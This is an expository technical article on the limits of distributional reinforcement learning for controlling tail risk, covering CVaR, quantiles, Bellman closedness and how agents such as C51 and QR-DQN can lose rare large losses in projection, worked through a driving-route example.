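# Limits of distributional reinforcement learning for controlling tail risk

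## What a return distribution is and how tail risk is measured

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect reward. Most methods work only with the average future reward, while distributional methods learn to predict its whole probability distribution. An action that usually does no harm but occasionally ends in disaster may have a better average than one that always brings a small loss, yet in surgery, driving or finance people often prefer the small loss. Tail risk is the risk of a rare, large loss, which lies in the thin end (the tail) of the distribution. Predicting the whole distribution looks like the obvious way to control this risk.

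The idea of learning the return distribution is nearly as old as the mathematics of reinforcement learning, and its early users mostly used it for specific purposes, such as risk-aware behaviour. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, revived it, arguing that an agent should learn the distribution for its own sake. Their agent still maximised the average return, and it scored well on Atari video games. The best-known distributional agents were therefore not originally designed for safety. Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland (2023) cover the theory at book length in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*.

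### Returns and the two Bellman equations

Reinforcement learning usually models an agent and its environment as a Markov decision process. At each step, the environment is in some state x and the agent takes an action a. The agent then receives a reward R and the environment moves to a next state X′. Both can be random, with probabilities that depend only on x and a. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state. The return Z is the sum of rewards from a given step on, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less (γ = 1 means no discounting). Because rewards and next states can be random, the return can be too. The return distribution is the probability distribution of Z when the agent starts with a given state and action and then follows a fixed policy.

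Most of what follows uses one small example, in which a driving agent chooses between two routes. The long way round always gives a return of −6. The shortcut gives a return of 0 when the road is dry, but one time in ten it is icy. On ice, the car crashes half the time, for a return of −100, and otherwise gets through unharmed, for a return of 0.

An agent that learns only averages uses the ordinary Bellman equation, which ties the expected return Q of an action to the expected returns one step later:

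Q(x,a) = E[R(x,a)] + γ E[Q(X′,A′)]

Here A′ is the action that the policy picks in the next state. The icy road has an expected return of −50, although no actual trip produces that return, and the dry road has an expected return of 0. Without discounting, the shortcut's expected return is therefore 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−50) = −5.

Bellemare and colleagues take away the expectations. Their distributional Bellman equation has random quantities on both sides:

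Z(x,a) has the same distribution as R(x,a) + γZ(X′,A′)

The equation multiplies each possible return from the next state and action by γ, adds the reward, and mixes the resulting distributions according to how likely each next state and action is. For the shortcut, there is a 0.9 probability that the next return is certain to be 0, and a 0.1 probability that it is equally likely to be 0 or −100. The mixture therefore gives 0 with probability 0.95 and −100 with probability 0.05. With a toll of 1 on the shortcut and γ = 0.9, the two returns would be −1 and −91. The two sides of the equation have the same probability distribution, but they need not be equal on any particular trip.

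Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, each pass of updates over all states and actions shrinks the error to at most γ times its previous size. They measured error by the Wasserstein distance (roughly, how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another). At γ = 0.9, seven passes more than halve the error. If the updates are exact and the full distributions can be stored, the predictions converge to the true return distribution, including its tail.

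Once the agent also improves its policy, the predicted means still converge to the best achievable ones, but the distributions may not. Bellemare and colleagues give an example with two final actions, where one gives a reward of 0 for certain and the other gives +1 or −1 with equal odds. Both have mean 0, so an agent that maximises the mean has no reason to prefer either, and under an awkward tie-breaking rule the predicted distribution one step earlier alternates between the two forever. The example is contrived, but the choice between actions with equal means and very different tails matters most to someone worried about tail risk, and maximising the mean does not settle it.

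As Bellemare and colleagues stress, a return distribution describes the randomness of the environment, not the agent's uncertainty about that environment. Suppose the agent has driven the shortcut thirty times. The chance that it has never crashed is 0.95³⁰, or about one in five, and in that case its data do not include the −100. A learned distribution that puts all its probability on 0 would then fit the data perfectly.

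### Quantile, CVaR and exponential utility

To compare actions by their tails, one must reduce each distribution to a number. The simplest is a quantile, the value below which a stated share of outcomes falls (in finance, "value at risk"). This definition needs to be more precise when single outcomes have positive probability. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, define the quantile at level α as the smallest return z for which the probability of getting z or less is at least α. For the shortcut, the 5% quantile is −100 and the 10% quantile is 0. If a crash gave a return of −1,000 instead of −100, the 10% quantile would still be 0, which is a weakness in a measure of large losses.

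Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, repairs this. CVaR at level α is the average return over the worst share α of outcomes, or in symbols

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) × the integral of the β-quantile of Z over β from 0 to α

The worst 5% of shortcut trips are all crashes, so the CVaR at α = 5% is −100. The worst 10% are half crashes and half uneventful trips, so the CVaR at α = 10% is −50, or −500 with the more severe crash. At α = 100%, CVaR is the mean, and as α shrinks towards 0 it approaches the worst possible outcome.

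CVaR is often described as the mean of all outcomes at or below the α-quantile, but Godbout and Durand state that form only for continuous distributions. Suppose the return is −100 in a crash, which has a 5% probability, and 0 otherwise. The 10% quantile is 0, so every outcome is at or below it, and averaging them all gives −5 instead of the correct −50. A programmer who averages simulated returns this way can make the same mistake without noticing if the data contain many ties. CVaR can be checked by computing it as the lowest mean an adversary could produce by multiplying the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α, with the probabilities still adding up to 1. At α = 10%, the adversary can raise the crash probability from 5% to 50%, which again gives a mean of −50.

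Exponential utility, also called entropic risk, uses no cut-off. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, define it as

(1/λ) log E[exp(λZ)]

When λ is negative, the measure is risk-averse because exp(λZ) grows very fast as the return gets worse. As λ approaches 0, the measure approaches the mean. For the shortcut at λ = −0.01, the expectation is 0.95 + 0.05 × e¹ ≈ 1.0859, its logarithm is about 0.0824, and dividing by −0.01 gives −8.24. At λ = −0.1 the result is −70.05. How risk-averse a given λ is depends on the scale of the rewards, so changing the units from dollars to cents requires dividing λ by 100 to keep the same attitude to risk.

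Set against the certain −6 of the long way round, the measures disagree:

| Measure | Shortcut | Long way | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −5 | −6 | Shortcut |
| 5% quantile | −100 | −6 | Long way |
| 10% quantile | 0 | −6 | Shortcut |
| CVaR at 5% | −100 | −6 | Long way |
| CVaR at 10% | −50 | −6 | Long way |
| Exponential utility, λ = −0.001 | −5.24 | −6 | Shortcut |
| Exponential utility, λ = −0.01 | −8.24 | −6 | Long way |
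| Exponential utility, λ = −0.1 | −70.05 | −6 | Long way |

"Risk-averse" is therefore not a specification until somebody has named the measure and its level.

Describing tail risk also requires stating when the measure is applied. Static risk applies it once, to the total return seen from the start, so it answers questions such as how bad the worst 5% of trips will be. Moghimi and Ku (2025) explain in *Beyond CVaR* that a dynamic risk measure evaluates risk at every time step and that its results are hard to interpret. The two can differ even on the shortcut, where chance enters twice, first with the ice and then with the crash. The shortcut's static CVaR at 10% is −50. Applied stage by stage, CVaR at 10% first assigns the icy road a value of −100, because the worst tenth of icy trips are all crashes. It then assigns −100 to the whole shortcut, because the worst tenth of all trips are the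 icy ones, and each of those now counts as −100.

### What C51, QR-DQN and IQN store

The three agents most often named in this context are all based on the deep Q-network (DQN), which outputs one number per action, the expected return. A distributional agent outputs a distribution of returns instead. It generally cannot store the exact distribution because, as Marthe and colleagues note, the number of distinct possible returns may grow exponentially with the number of steps. It therefore has to use an approximation, and the three agents differ mainly in how they approximate the distribution.

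C51, the agent of Bellemare and colleagues, stores probabilities on a fixed grid of returns. The published version has 51 grid points between −10 and 10, a range the designer must choose beforehand, and the network predicts the probability of each point for each action. An update shifts and shrinks the returns, so they rarely land on grid points, and a projection step divides their probability among the neighbouring points.

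QR-DQN, introduced by Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017) in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, instead fixes the probabilities and learns the return values, so their range doesn't have to be set in advance. Each action gets K equally weighted values (200 in the paper's Atari experiments), and training moves each value towards a particular quantile. In the basic form of the method, the estimate of the 5% quantile moves up by a step of size 0.05 when a sampled return is above it and down by a step of size 0.95 when one is below it. These steps balance when 5% of returns fall below the estimate.

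*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) introduces the implicit quantile network, or IQN, which takes a level τ between 0 and 1 along with the state and outputs the return at that quantile for each action. Training uses randomly drawn levels instead of a fixed list, so the network learns the whole curve from probabilities to returns. The accuracy of the approximation then depends on the size of the network and the amount of training. To choose an action, the agent averages each action's outputs at 32 random levels.

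That average estimates the mean return, and in their standard form all three agents pick the action with the highest mean, as DQN does. Bellemare and colleagues left choosing actions by the full distribution to future work, and the IQN paper describes the policies of its predecessors as "based entirely on the mean". A QR-DQN agent with perfect knowledge of the two roads would have ten values at −100 and 190 at 0 for the shortcut, with a mean of −5, and 200 values at −6 for the long way. It would take the shortcut every time because −5 is the higher mean, even though its own output includes the crash.

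### Predicting the tail, getting it right, and acting on it

Saying that a distributional agent predicts the tail is different from saying that it predicts the tail accurately or acts to improve it. These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

These agents predict a tail almost by construction, and sometimes the prediction is visibly sensible. Bellemare and colleagues give an example from the game Space Invaders in which three of the available actions fired the laser too early and eventually lost the game. C51 gave those actions a significant probability of a return of 0, separate from the higher returns that came with survival, whereas an expected-value agent would have averaged these outcomes into one number.

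Distributional methods can learn inaccurate return distributions. Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019), in *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, tested several methods on a short chain of states whose true return distribution they could compute. All of them fitted the reward at the end of the chain well. Further back, after repeated updates, the categorical method (C51's way of storing distributions) overestimated the variance, and a naive attempt to learn expectiles, a relative of quantiles, collapsed to a single value. C51's error is hard to detect from an agent's score because the method preserves the mean while inflating the variance, and an agent that acts on the mean can score well even when its estimate of the tail is wrong. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues found better results in a small gridworld, where quantile learning came close to the distribution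 of 1,000 simulated runs. But they measured closeness over the whole distribution, and only ten of those runs make up the worst 1%.

Agents that maximise the mean do not try to improve the tail, but IQN can be set to do so. If it draws the levels τ only from 0 to 0.1, for example, the average of its outputs estimates CVaR at 10%. Dabney and colleagues tested this approach on six Atari games. Two clearly risk-averse settings, including CVaR, beat the standard agent in Asterix and Assault, but the CVaR version did somewhat worse than the standard agent in Q*bert and Space Invaders. They suspected that risk aversion may serve as a rule of thumb for staying alive, which earns more points in many games. They reported average scores, however, so the experiment does not show whether the worst episodes improved. A more fundamental problem, according to Moghimi and Ku, who cite earlier work by Lim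 and Malik, is that applying a fixed risk measure afresh at each step yields policies that are optimal for neither static nor dynamic risk.

Acting on risk does not always require the full return distribution. Exponential utility, for example, has its own Bellman equation, which Marthe and colleagues trace to work from 1972.

A builder who wants the agent to take the long way round, and for the right reason, has a series of decisions to make, each of which narrows the ones after it:

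1. which statistics of the return to learn, given that only some can pass exactly from one state to the one before it;
2. in what form to store the distribution, and whether that form has room for a 5% chance of −100;
3. how far to trust the lowest stored values, given the data behind them;
4. by what rule to turn the stored distribution into actions, if the worry is static risk;
5. how to find out, when the agent beats a DQN, whether the distribution was the cause;
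6. how to test, and over how many episodes, whether large losses have in fact become rarer or smaller.

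## Which statistics of the return can be computed step by step

An agent that cannot store a whole return distribution stores a few statistics of it. At each update, it recomputes them from the reward and the same statistics at the next state. This loses no information for the mean, because the mean return of an action depends on the next state's return only through its mean. It does lose information for quantiles and CVaR. For example, the 10% quantile at one state depends on features of the next state's return that the 10% quantile there doesn't capture, and more training cannot recover this missing information.

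Rowland and colleagues call a set of statistics Bellman closed if one formula gives the values of the whole set at any state and action, using only the discount factor, the reward and the values of the same statistics at the next state and action. The formula may use the probabilities of the different rewards and next states, but it has to be the same in every environment. Without this condition, the definition would include sets of statistics that can be computed this way only in a particular environment. For example, if every trip on the shortcut returns either 0 or −100, a mean of −5 implies a 5% crash probability, which is enough to compute any quantile for that road.

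### Moments and their Bellman equations

The k-th moment of a return Z is E[Zᵏ], so the first moment M₁ is the mean and the second moment M₂ is the average squared return. To find a Bellman equation for M₂, take a reward r followed by a discounted return γZ and expand the square:

(r + γZ)² = r² + 2γrZ + γ²Z²

Averaging over rewards, next states and later returns gives

M₂(x,a) = E[R² + 2γR·M₁(X′,A′) + γ²·M₂(X′,A′)]

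The right-hand side contains only the first two moments at the next state, so the pair is Bellman closed. In the shortcut with a toll of 1 and γ = 0.9, the icy road has M₁ = −50 and M₂ = 5,000, and the dry road has 0 for both. Averaged over the two roads, these become −5 and 500. The second moment at the start is therefore 1 + 2 × 0.9 × (−1) × (−5) + 0.81 × 500 = 415. We get the same result directly from the returns, which are −1 with probability 0.95 and −91 with probability 0.05, since 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 8,281 = 415.

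The same expansion works for any power. The k-th moment depends only on moments 1 to k at the next state, so the first K moments form a closed set for every K. Rowland and colleagues and Marthe and colleagues both trace this result to Matthew Sobel's 1982 paper on the variance of discounted Markov decision processes.

Variance on its own is not closed. Without the toll, the variance of the return is 2,500 on the icy road and 0 on the dry one, which averages to 250, but the shortcut's true variance is 475. The missing 225 comes from the gap between the two roads' means, which can't be computed from the variances but can be if the mean is added to the set. Closedness is thus a property of a set of statistics, and a statistic that is not closed on its own may belong to a closed set.

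### Two worlds that a 10% quantile cannot tell apart

Suppose a state leads to A or B with equal probability, with no reward on the way and no discounting. The return from B is always 0. The return from A is either −10 or 0, and the probability of −10 is 15% in one version of the example and 50% in another.

| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of −10 at A | 15% | 50% |
| 10% quantile at A | −10 | −10 |
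| CVaR at 10% at A | −10 | −10 |
| 10% quantile and CVaR at B | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of −10 from the start | 7.5% | 25% |
| 10% quantile at the start | 0 | −10 |
| CVaR at 10% at the start | −7.5 | −10 |

A formula that takes only the 10% quantiles at A and B has the same inputs in both worlds, so it returns the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong in at least one of them. Using CVaR instead of the quantile, or storing both, does not fix this. Neither does training a neural network on unlimited data, because its inputs would still be the same in both worlds.

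Trips from the start split evenly between A and B, so the worst 10% of all trips can include up to the worst 20% of trips through A. Computing the start's CVaR at 10% therefore requires A's CVaR at 20%, which is −7.5 in the first world and −10 in the second. If only a quarter of trips went through A, it would require A's CVaR at 40%. The required level depends on the transition probabilities, which differ from state to state, so computing CVaR exactly at one level ends up requiring it at every level.

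The mean at A differs between these two worlds (−1.5 against −5), so perhaps the quantile can be computed step by step if it is tracked with the right other statistics, as the variance can when it is tracked with the mean.

### Why only moments survive discounting

Rowland and colleagues first answered this question for expectations, meaning statistics of the form E[h(Z)] for some function h. Examples are the k-th moment, where h(x) = xᵏ, and the probability of a return below −50, where h is 1 below −50 and 0 elsewhere. Their Theorem 4.3 states that, with discounting, a finite set of such statistics is Bellman closed only if it is equivalent to the first L moments for some L. "Equivalent" means that each statistic in the set is a constant plus a weighted sum of those moments, and each of those moments is a weighted sum of the statistics in the set.

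When a statistic of the return can't be computed step by step, the usual reason is that updating it requires other statistics the agent hasn't stored. The probability that the return falls below a threshold is an example. After a reward of −1 with γ = 0.9, the return falls below −50 exactly when the next state's return falls below −54.4. The agent therefore needs the next state's probability at −54.4 rather than −50, and the step after that requires another threshold, so a finite set of stored probabilities soon becomes insufficient.

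The proof turns this observation into a general argument. Suppose that the statistics with functions h₁, …, h_K form a closed set, and fix a reward r. Closedness requires E[h_k(r + γZ)] to be some function of the K stored numbers E[h₁(Z)], …, E[h_K(Z)]. All of these are expectations, so mixing two distributions of Z in equal parts simply averages each number. The unknown function must respect such averaging for every mixture, and this forces it to be affine, that is, a constant plus a weighted sum:

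E[h_k(r + γZ)] = a₀ + a₁E[h₁(Z)] + … + a_K E[h_K(Z)]

The weights may depend on r and γ but not on the distribution of Z. The equation must therefore hold even when Z takes a single value x for certain, in which case the expectations drop out:

h_k(r + γx) = a₀ + a₁h₁(x) + … + a_K h_K(x)

Since r can be any number, every shifted copy of h_k (after the stretch by γ) is a combination of the same K functions and a constant. Very few functions have so limited a family of shifted copies. The step function behind the threshold probability does not, since a step at a new place is never a combination of steps elsewhere. Rowland and colleagues cite a 1970 theorem by Martin Engert, according to which a finite-dimensional space of functions that is closed under shifts consists of combinations of functions of the form

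x^ℓ exp(λx)

where ℓ is a whole number, zero or above, and λ may be complex, which also lets in sines and cosines.

Discounting then rules out the exponentials. Since exp(λ(r + γx)) = exp(λr) × exp(λγx), adding r only multiplies the function by a constant, but discounting changes λ to λγ. To compute the statistic for λ = −0.01 at γ = 0.9, the agent needs the one for −0.009 at the next state, then −0.0081, and so on without repetition. No finite set contains them all unless λ is 0, which leaves only the powers of x. Computing the moment for one power requires the moments for all lower powers, as the expansion of the square showed, so the only finite sets that work consist of all moments up to some order.

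With γ = 1 the exponent never changes, so functions of the form x^ℓ exp(λx) are still allowed. Later papers quote the theorem both with and without these exponentials. Marthe and colleagues include them because they work without discounting. Their version is consistent with the original, which assumes a different γ.

The difference matters a good deal for tail risk because the exponentials include E[exp(λZ)], the quantity inside exponential utility. For the undiscounted shortcut at λ = −0.01, this quantity is about 1.859 on the icy road and 1 on the dry one. The average, 0.1 × 1.859 + 0.9 × 1 ≈ 1.0859, gives the exponential utility of −8.24 exactly. Adding a discount factor of 0.99, perhaps only to stabilise training, makes this exact step-by-step calculation impossible. Marthe and colleagues point to a 1987 method by Chung and Sobel that handles discounting by changing the utility at each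 step, but the resulting policy depends on the step number as well as the state.

Theorem 4.3 also implies that C51's statistics are not closed. The probabilities C51 stores are equivalent to expectations of functions that equal 1 up to one grid point and slope down to 0 at the next, and these functions are not polynomials.

### Quantiles, whatever accompanies them

The affine step of the proof does not apply to quantiles, because they are not expectations. Rowland and colleagues therefore gave a separate counterexample (their Lemma 4.4) for the K quantiles that QR-DQN stores, at levels 1/(2K), 3/(2K) and so on. In an example with K = 10 and γ = 0.9, a start state with no reward leads with equal probability to one of two final states. In the first scenario, the reward is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in one final state and between 0.1 and 1.1 in the other. In the second scenario,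 each final state's reward is drawn with equal probability from its own ten quantiles in the first scenario. Each final state therefore has the same stored quantiles in both scenarios.

At the start, the 5% quantile in the first scenario is γ/K = 0.09. For the second, Rowland and colleagues give 3γ/(2K) = 0.135. But the lowest possible return there, γ/(2K) = 0.045, has a probability of exactly 5%, so any value from 0.045 to 0.135 qualifies as the 5% quantile. The usual convention takes the lower end of this range, while the printed value is the upper end. Both differ from 0.09, so the lemma holds under either convention. A third convention takes the midpoint, which is 0.09. The same ambiguity arises at all ten levels, so the counterexample disappears under that convention. The example with A and B has no such ambiguity and does not depend on the convention.

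Cho, Han and colleagues (2025) object to the counterexample on other grounds, arguing in *Bellman Unbiasedness* that it tacitly assumes a linear update, whereas a quantile of a mixture is not the mixture of the quantiles. This objection appears mistaken. The second scenario is a possible environment with its own true quantiles. Since the two scenarios have the same inputs but different correct outputs, no formula, linear or not, can be right in both.

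Their own, stronger theorem shows that no finite set of additional statistics makes a quantile Bellman closed. The proof mixes an unknown return with a second return that has only two possible values, and varies the probabilities of those values. For example, let A's return lie between −100 and 0, and let B's return be −100 with probability q and 0 otherwise. If the start leads to A or B with equal probability, the 10% quantile at the start is A's quantile at level 20% − q. Setting q to 5% gives A's 15% quantile, and setting it to 15% gives A's 5% quantile. Changing the chance of reaching A gives A's higher quantiles too. A closed set that includes the 10% quantile would have to give the correct 10% quantile at the start for every such B and every chance of reaching A, so its values at A would have to determine A's entire distribution.

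The proof assumes that finitely many numbers cannot do that. Strictly, they can, because one real number can encode arbitrarily many others by interleaving their digits. But no such encoding is continuous, so a tiny error in the stored number could produce a completely different distribution, which makes the encoding useless for a learning agent. The theorem looks secure if we also require continuity. The same argument then applies to CVaR, which Marthe and colleagues had listed in 2023 among the statistics not known to belong to any closed set.

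Before each update, a quantile agent has to assume a full distribution that fits its stored numbers and treat it as the real one, a step Rowland and colleagues call imputation. QR-DQN treats its K stored values as equally likely outcomes. If the return is either −10 or 0 and the agent stores quantiles at the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% levels, any probability of −10 from 10% up to just under 30% produces one stored −10 and four zeros. The next update treats that probability as 20% in all of these cases. Storing more quantiles reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it.

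Some nonlinear statistics can be computed step by step. Cho and colleagues note that the maximum and the minimum of the return are Bellman closed. The worst possible return of an action is the lowest value of r + γ × (worst return at the next state) over all possible next rewards and states. For the shortcut with its toll, this gives −1 + 0.9 × (−100) = −91, which is exact. However, the minimum doesn't depend on how likely each outcome is. It would still be −91 if the crash happened once in a billion trips, and an agent that maximised it would refuse nearly every action that could possibly lead to disaster.

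### What changes when the agent learns from samples

Closedness assumes that one can average over all possible next states, but a learning agent usually does not know their probabilities and sees only the next states that occur. Cho and colleagues therefore add a second condition, Bellman unbiasedness, which a set of statistics meets if some way of combining its values at a finite number of sampled next states gives the correct value on average.

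Moments can easily be computed step by step, because the moment of a mixture is the average of its components' moments. For the toll-free shortcut, a single sampled trip gives a target for M₂ of 5,000 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, so the targets average to the correct 500. Averaging does not work for quantiles. The sampled 10% quantile is −100 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, so the average is −10, while the correct value is 0. According to Cho and colleagues, no other way of combining sampled quantiles is unbiased in general.

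The two conditions are independent of each other, as their classification shows:

| Stored statistics | Bellman closed | Bellman unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| First K moments | Yes | Yes |
| Mean and variance | Yes | Yes, from two or more sampled next states |
| Minimum or maximum | Yes | No |
| C51's grid probabilities | No | Yes |
| Quantiles | No | No |

The agent cannot estimate the minimum from samples without bias. A sample without an icy road contains no information about the −100, so the agent cannot calculate how far to lower its estimate. C51 can average its sampled targets without bias, but those targets already contain the error of earlier projections.

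The entry for mean and variance needs care in code. Cho and colleagues print an estimator that adds the average of the sampled variances to the spread of the sampled means, dividing by the number of samples k in both terms. The spread of the means should be divided by k − 1. With two sampled next states, their version gives the shortcut an average variance of 250 + 112.5 = 362.5 instead of 475. Storing the second moment and subtracting the squared mean at the end avoids this problem and works with one next state at a time, but it is sensitive to small numerical errors when the mean is large relative to the standard deviation. If the mean return is 1,000 and the standard deviation is 10, the second moment is 1,000,100, and an error of one part in ten thousand in it is as large as the variance. Subtracting a constant baseline from the returns helps.

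Cho and colleagues also claim that sets of moments are the only finite sets of statistics that satisfy both conditions, even when nonlinear statistics are allowed. Their proof assumes that the value of any unbiased statistic for a mixture of distributions is the weighted average of its values for the components. This is false of the variance, which they give as an example of a nonlinear statistic. The claim may be true if it means that such sets can contain no information beyond what is in the moments, but the proof does not establish it for nonlinear statistics.

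### How far mean and variance constrain the tail

For a fixed policy, an agent can learn the mean and variance without the error that accumulates from state to state when it learns quantiles. Once the mean has converged, each full pass of updates multiplies the remaining error in the second moment by at most γ², or 0.81 at γ = 0.9. A neural network adds its own errors, but it is still trained toward a correct target.

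These two numbers put a floor under CVaR. Recall that CVaR at level α is the lowest mean, E[WZ], that an adversary can produce with probability weights W between 0 and 1/α that average 1. The change in the mean, E[WZ] − μ, is the covariance of W and Z, which cannot be lower than minus the product of their standard deviations. The variance of W is E[W²] − 1. Because W never exceeds 1/α, E[W²] is at most (1/α)E[W] = 1/α, so the variance is at most (1 − α)/α. Hence

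CVaR_α(Z) ≥ μ − σ√((1 − α)/α)

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of the return. No assumption about the shape of the distribution enters. At α = 10% the floor lies 3 standard deviations below the mean, at 5% about 4.4, and at 1% about 9.95.

For the toll-free shortcut, μ = −5 and σ = √475 ≈ 21.8. The floor at 5% is exactly −100, which is the true CVaR, because the formula's worst case is a single bad outcome with probability α. At 10% the floor is about −70, while the true CVaR is −50. At 1% the floor is about −222, more than twice as bad as the worst possible trip.

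A builder can use this as a one-sided check. Suppose CVaR at 1% must be no worse than −50. A route with a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 4 passes, because its CVaR can't be below about −46 whatever its distribution. A route that fails the check may still be safe. If its returns are normally distributed, the true CVaR at 1% is only about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, so the check requires nearly four times the necessary margin.

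The mean and variance also cannot rank risks reliably. A route that returns about −5.7 on 999 of 1,000 trips and about +684 on the other has the same mean and variance as the shortcut, but its CVaR at 1% is −5.7, while the shortcut's is −100. A rare gain raises variance as much as a rare loss equally far from the mean, so an agent that penalises variance would be indifferent between the two routes.

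Higher moments narrow the range of possible CVaR values. By a similar argument (Hölder's inequality in place of the covariance bound), CVaR at level α lies no further below the mean than the fourth root of m₄/α, where m₄ = E[(Z − μ)⁴] follows from the first four moments. At α = 1%, this raises the lower bound on the shortcut's CVaR from −222 to about −147. For normally distributed returns, it reduces the maximum distance below the mean from 9.95 standard deviations to about 4.2. The difficulty is that one network has to learn moments of very different scales. The shortcut's mean is −5, but its fourth moment is 5,000,000. Cho and colleagues address this in their moment-learning algorithm by dividing the n-th moment by H^(n−1), where H is the number of steps in an episode and rewards lie between 0 and 1. They prove that the algorithm learns efficiently, but it chooses actions by the first moment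 plus an exploration bonus, so the guarantee concerns the average return.

Errors in the estimated mean and variance also carry over to the floor. After thirty shortcut trips without a crash, the sample mean and variance are both 0, so the formula gives a CVaR of 0 at every level.

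## How the stored form of the distribution hides rare losses

Even when an agent has the exact rewards and transition probabilities, the return distribution it computes can be wrong, because after each update it has to fit the result into the limited form it can store. This step, called the projection, adds a small error at each state, and the next update carries the error back to earlier states. A rare, large loss can disappear from the distribution in the process.

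### The two projections

When an update produces a return w between two neighbouring points of the grid z₁ < z₂ < … < z_K, the categorical method divides its probability as follows:

share of z_k = (z_{k+1} − w) / (z_{k+1} − z_k)

share of z_{k+1} = (w − z_k) / (z_{k+1} − z_k)

The nearer point gets the larger share, which keeps the mean unchanged. Returns below z₁ count as z₁, and returns above z_K count as z_K.

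The shortcut with a toll of 1 and γ = 0.9 returns −1 with probability 0.95 and −91 with probability 0.05. Storing this distribution on a grid with a point every 10 from −100 to 0 moves 90% of the probability at −91 to −90 and the other 10% to −100. Likewise, 90% of the probability at −1 moves to 0 and 10% to −10. The mean stays at −5.5, but the variance rises from 384.75 to 393.75, and CVaR at 10% falls from −46 to −50.5.

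If the grid covers every possible return, the policy is fixed and updates are exact, projection error can make a categorical agent's CVaR estimate much worse than the true value but never better. The projection replaces a guaranteed outcome with a gamble that has the same mean, which cannot raise the average over the worst share of outcomes. Later updates shift, shrink and mix these gambles but don't undo them. Each projection can increase the variance by as much as a quarter of the squared grid spacing, and over many steps the total increase can approach that amount divided by 1 − γ². C51's published grid has a spacing of 0.4, so at γ = 0.99 the estimated distribution of a guaranteed return could have a standard deviation of about 1.4.

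Clipping at the ends of the grid can hide losses. C51's grid stops at −10, so a crash with a return of −100 counts as −10. This raises the toll-free shortcut's CVaR at 10% from −50 to −5, making it look better than the long way round, which always returns −6. Rowland and colleagues constructed a similar case with two actions. The first has a mean return of 1 and a long tail of gains. The second has a mean of 0.85, a maximum of 1.85 and a long tail of losses. On a grid of 0, 1 and 2, the clipped means are about 0.86 and 1.01, so the agent chooses the second action. The quantile method made the same choice in their test because its stored values missed the extremes of both tails.

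The quantile method places the k-th of its K values at

z_k = the quantile of the updated distribution at level (2k − 1)/(2K)

With K = 200, the levels are 0.25%, 0.75% and so on up to 99.75%. Dabney and colleagues proved that these levels give the closest fit, in Wasserstein distance, possible with K equally weighted values. But the lowest stored value represents the worst 1/K of outcomes by their median, which doesn't depend on how bad the very worst of them are. If the worst outcome has a probability below 1/(2K), no stored value reflects it, however large the loss.

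Imputation turns the stored statistics back into a full distribution before the next update, but it cannot recover a loss that the projection removed. Rowland and colleagues require the imputed distribution to have exactly the stored statistics, which no longer contain any information about that loss.

### A chain of 100 steps whose losses disappear

In an example chain of 100 steps without discounting, the agent loses 1,000 with probability 0.002 at each step and otherwise receives 0. The chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%. The mean return is −200, and CVaR at 10% is about −1,186, which is below −1,000 because some runs contain two or more losses.

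A quantile agent with K = 200 starts from the last step, where the loss has a probability of 0.2%. Its lowest stored level is 0.25%, so all 200 values are 0. One step earlier, the agent combines another 0.2% chance of a loss with a future whose stored values are all 0. The projection removes the loss again, and this repeats at every step back to the start, so the learned distribution is 0 with certainty.

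If c of the K stored values contain at least one loss, one step earlier that number becomes

c + 0.002 × (K − c), rounded to the nearest whole number

At K = 200 the increase is 0.4, which rounds to 0 every time. The table gives the results for other choices, with exact halves rounded up.

| Stored form | Chance of a loss | Mean | CVaR at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 18.1% | −200 | −1,186 |
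| 200 quantiles | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 300 quantiles | 17% | −170 | −1,000 |
| 400 quantiles | 25% | −250 | −1,000 |
| 500 quantiles | 20% | −200 | −1,000 |
| 2,000 quantiles | 18.2% | −200 | −1,185 |
| 200 quantiles, one projection every 10 steps | 18% | −200 | −1,200 |
| Grid from −5,000 to 0, spacing 1,000 | 18.1% | −200 | −1,186 |
| Grid from −15,000 to 0, spacing 3,000 | 6.5% | −200 | −2,000 |
| Grid with only −500 and 0 | 18.1% | −91 | −500 |

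Adding quantiles improves the estimate, but unevenly. With 300, the number of values with a loss rises by one per step until it reaches 51, and then the increase rounds to 0. The close match at 100 steps is a coincidence, since the agent would still estimate a 17% chance of a loss after 10,000 steps, when one is practically certain. With 400 quantiles, each increase of 0.6 to 0.8 rounds up to 1, so the agent overestimates the chance of a loss. The results become reliable only when K is several times 1/0.002 = 500. In an agent such as QR-DQN, which compares each stored value with each target value, going from 200 to 2,000 quantiles raises the number of comparisons per transition from 40,000 to 4 million.

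The relevant probability is per step, so an agent that acts more often is more likely to miss the same risk. A robot that makes 50 decisions per second and crashes once an hour has a crash probability of 1 in 180,000 per decision. It would need 90,000 quantiles for the lowest level to reflect the crash.

Projecting less often takes less computation. If each update adds up ten steps of rewards before projecting, the chance of a loss per update is nearly 2%, and the original 200 quantiles give a CVaR of −1,200. This requires learning from multi-step returns, which are noisier and can include actions chosen by an older policy.

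The grid with a spacing of 1,000 is the most accurate here, even though it stores only six probabilities, because the possible returns fall exactly on its points. A designer rarely knows the possible returns well enough to arrange this, and discounting would move them off the grid. With a spacing of 3,000, each loss of 1,000 is stored as a one-in-three chance of losing 3,000, so the agent underestimates how often losses occur, yet its CVaR is too pessimistic. The grid that stops at −500 stores the correct frequency of losses but understates their size.

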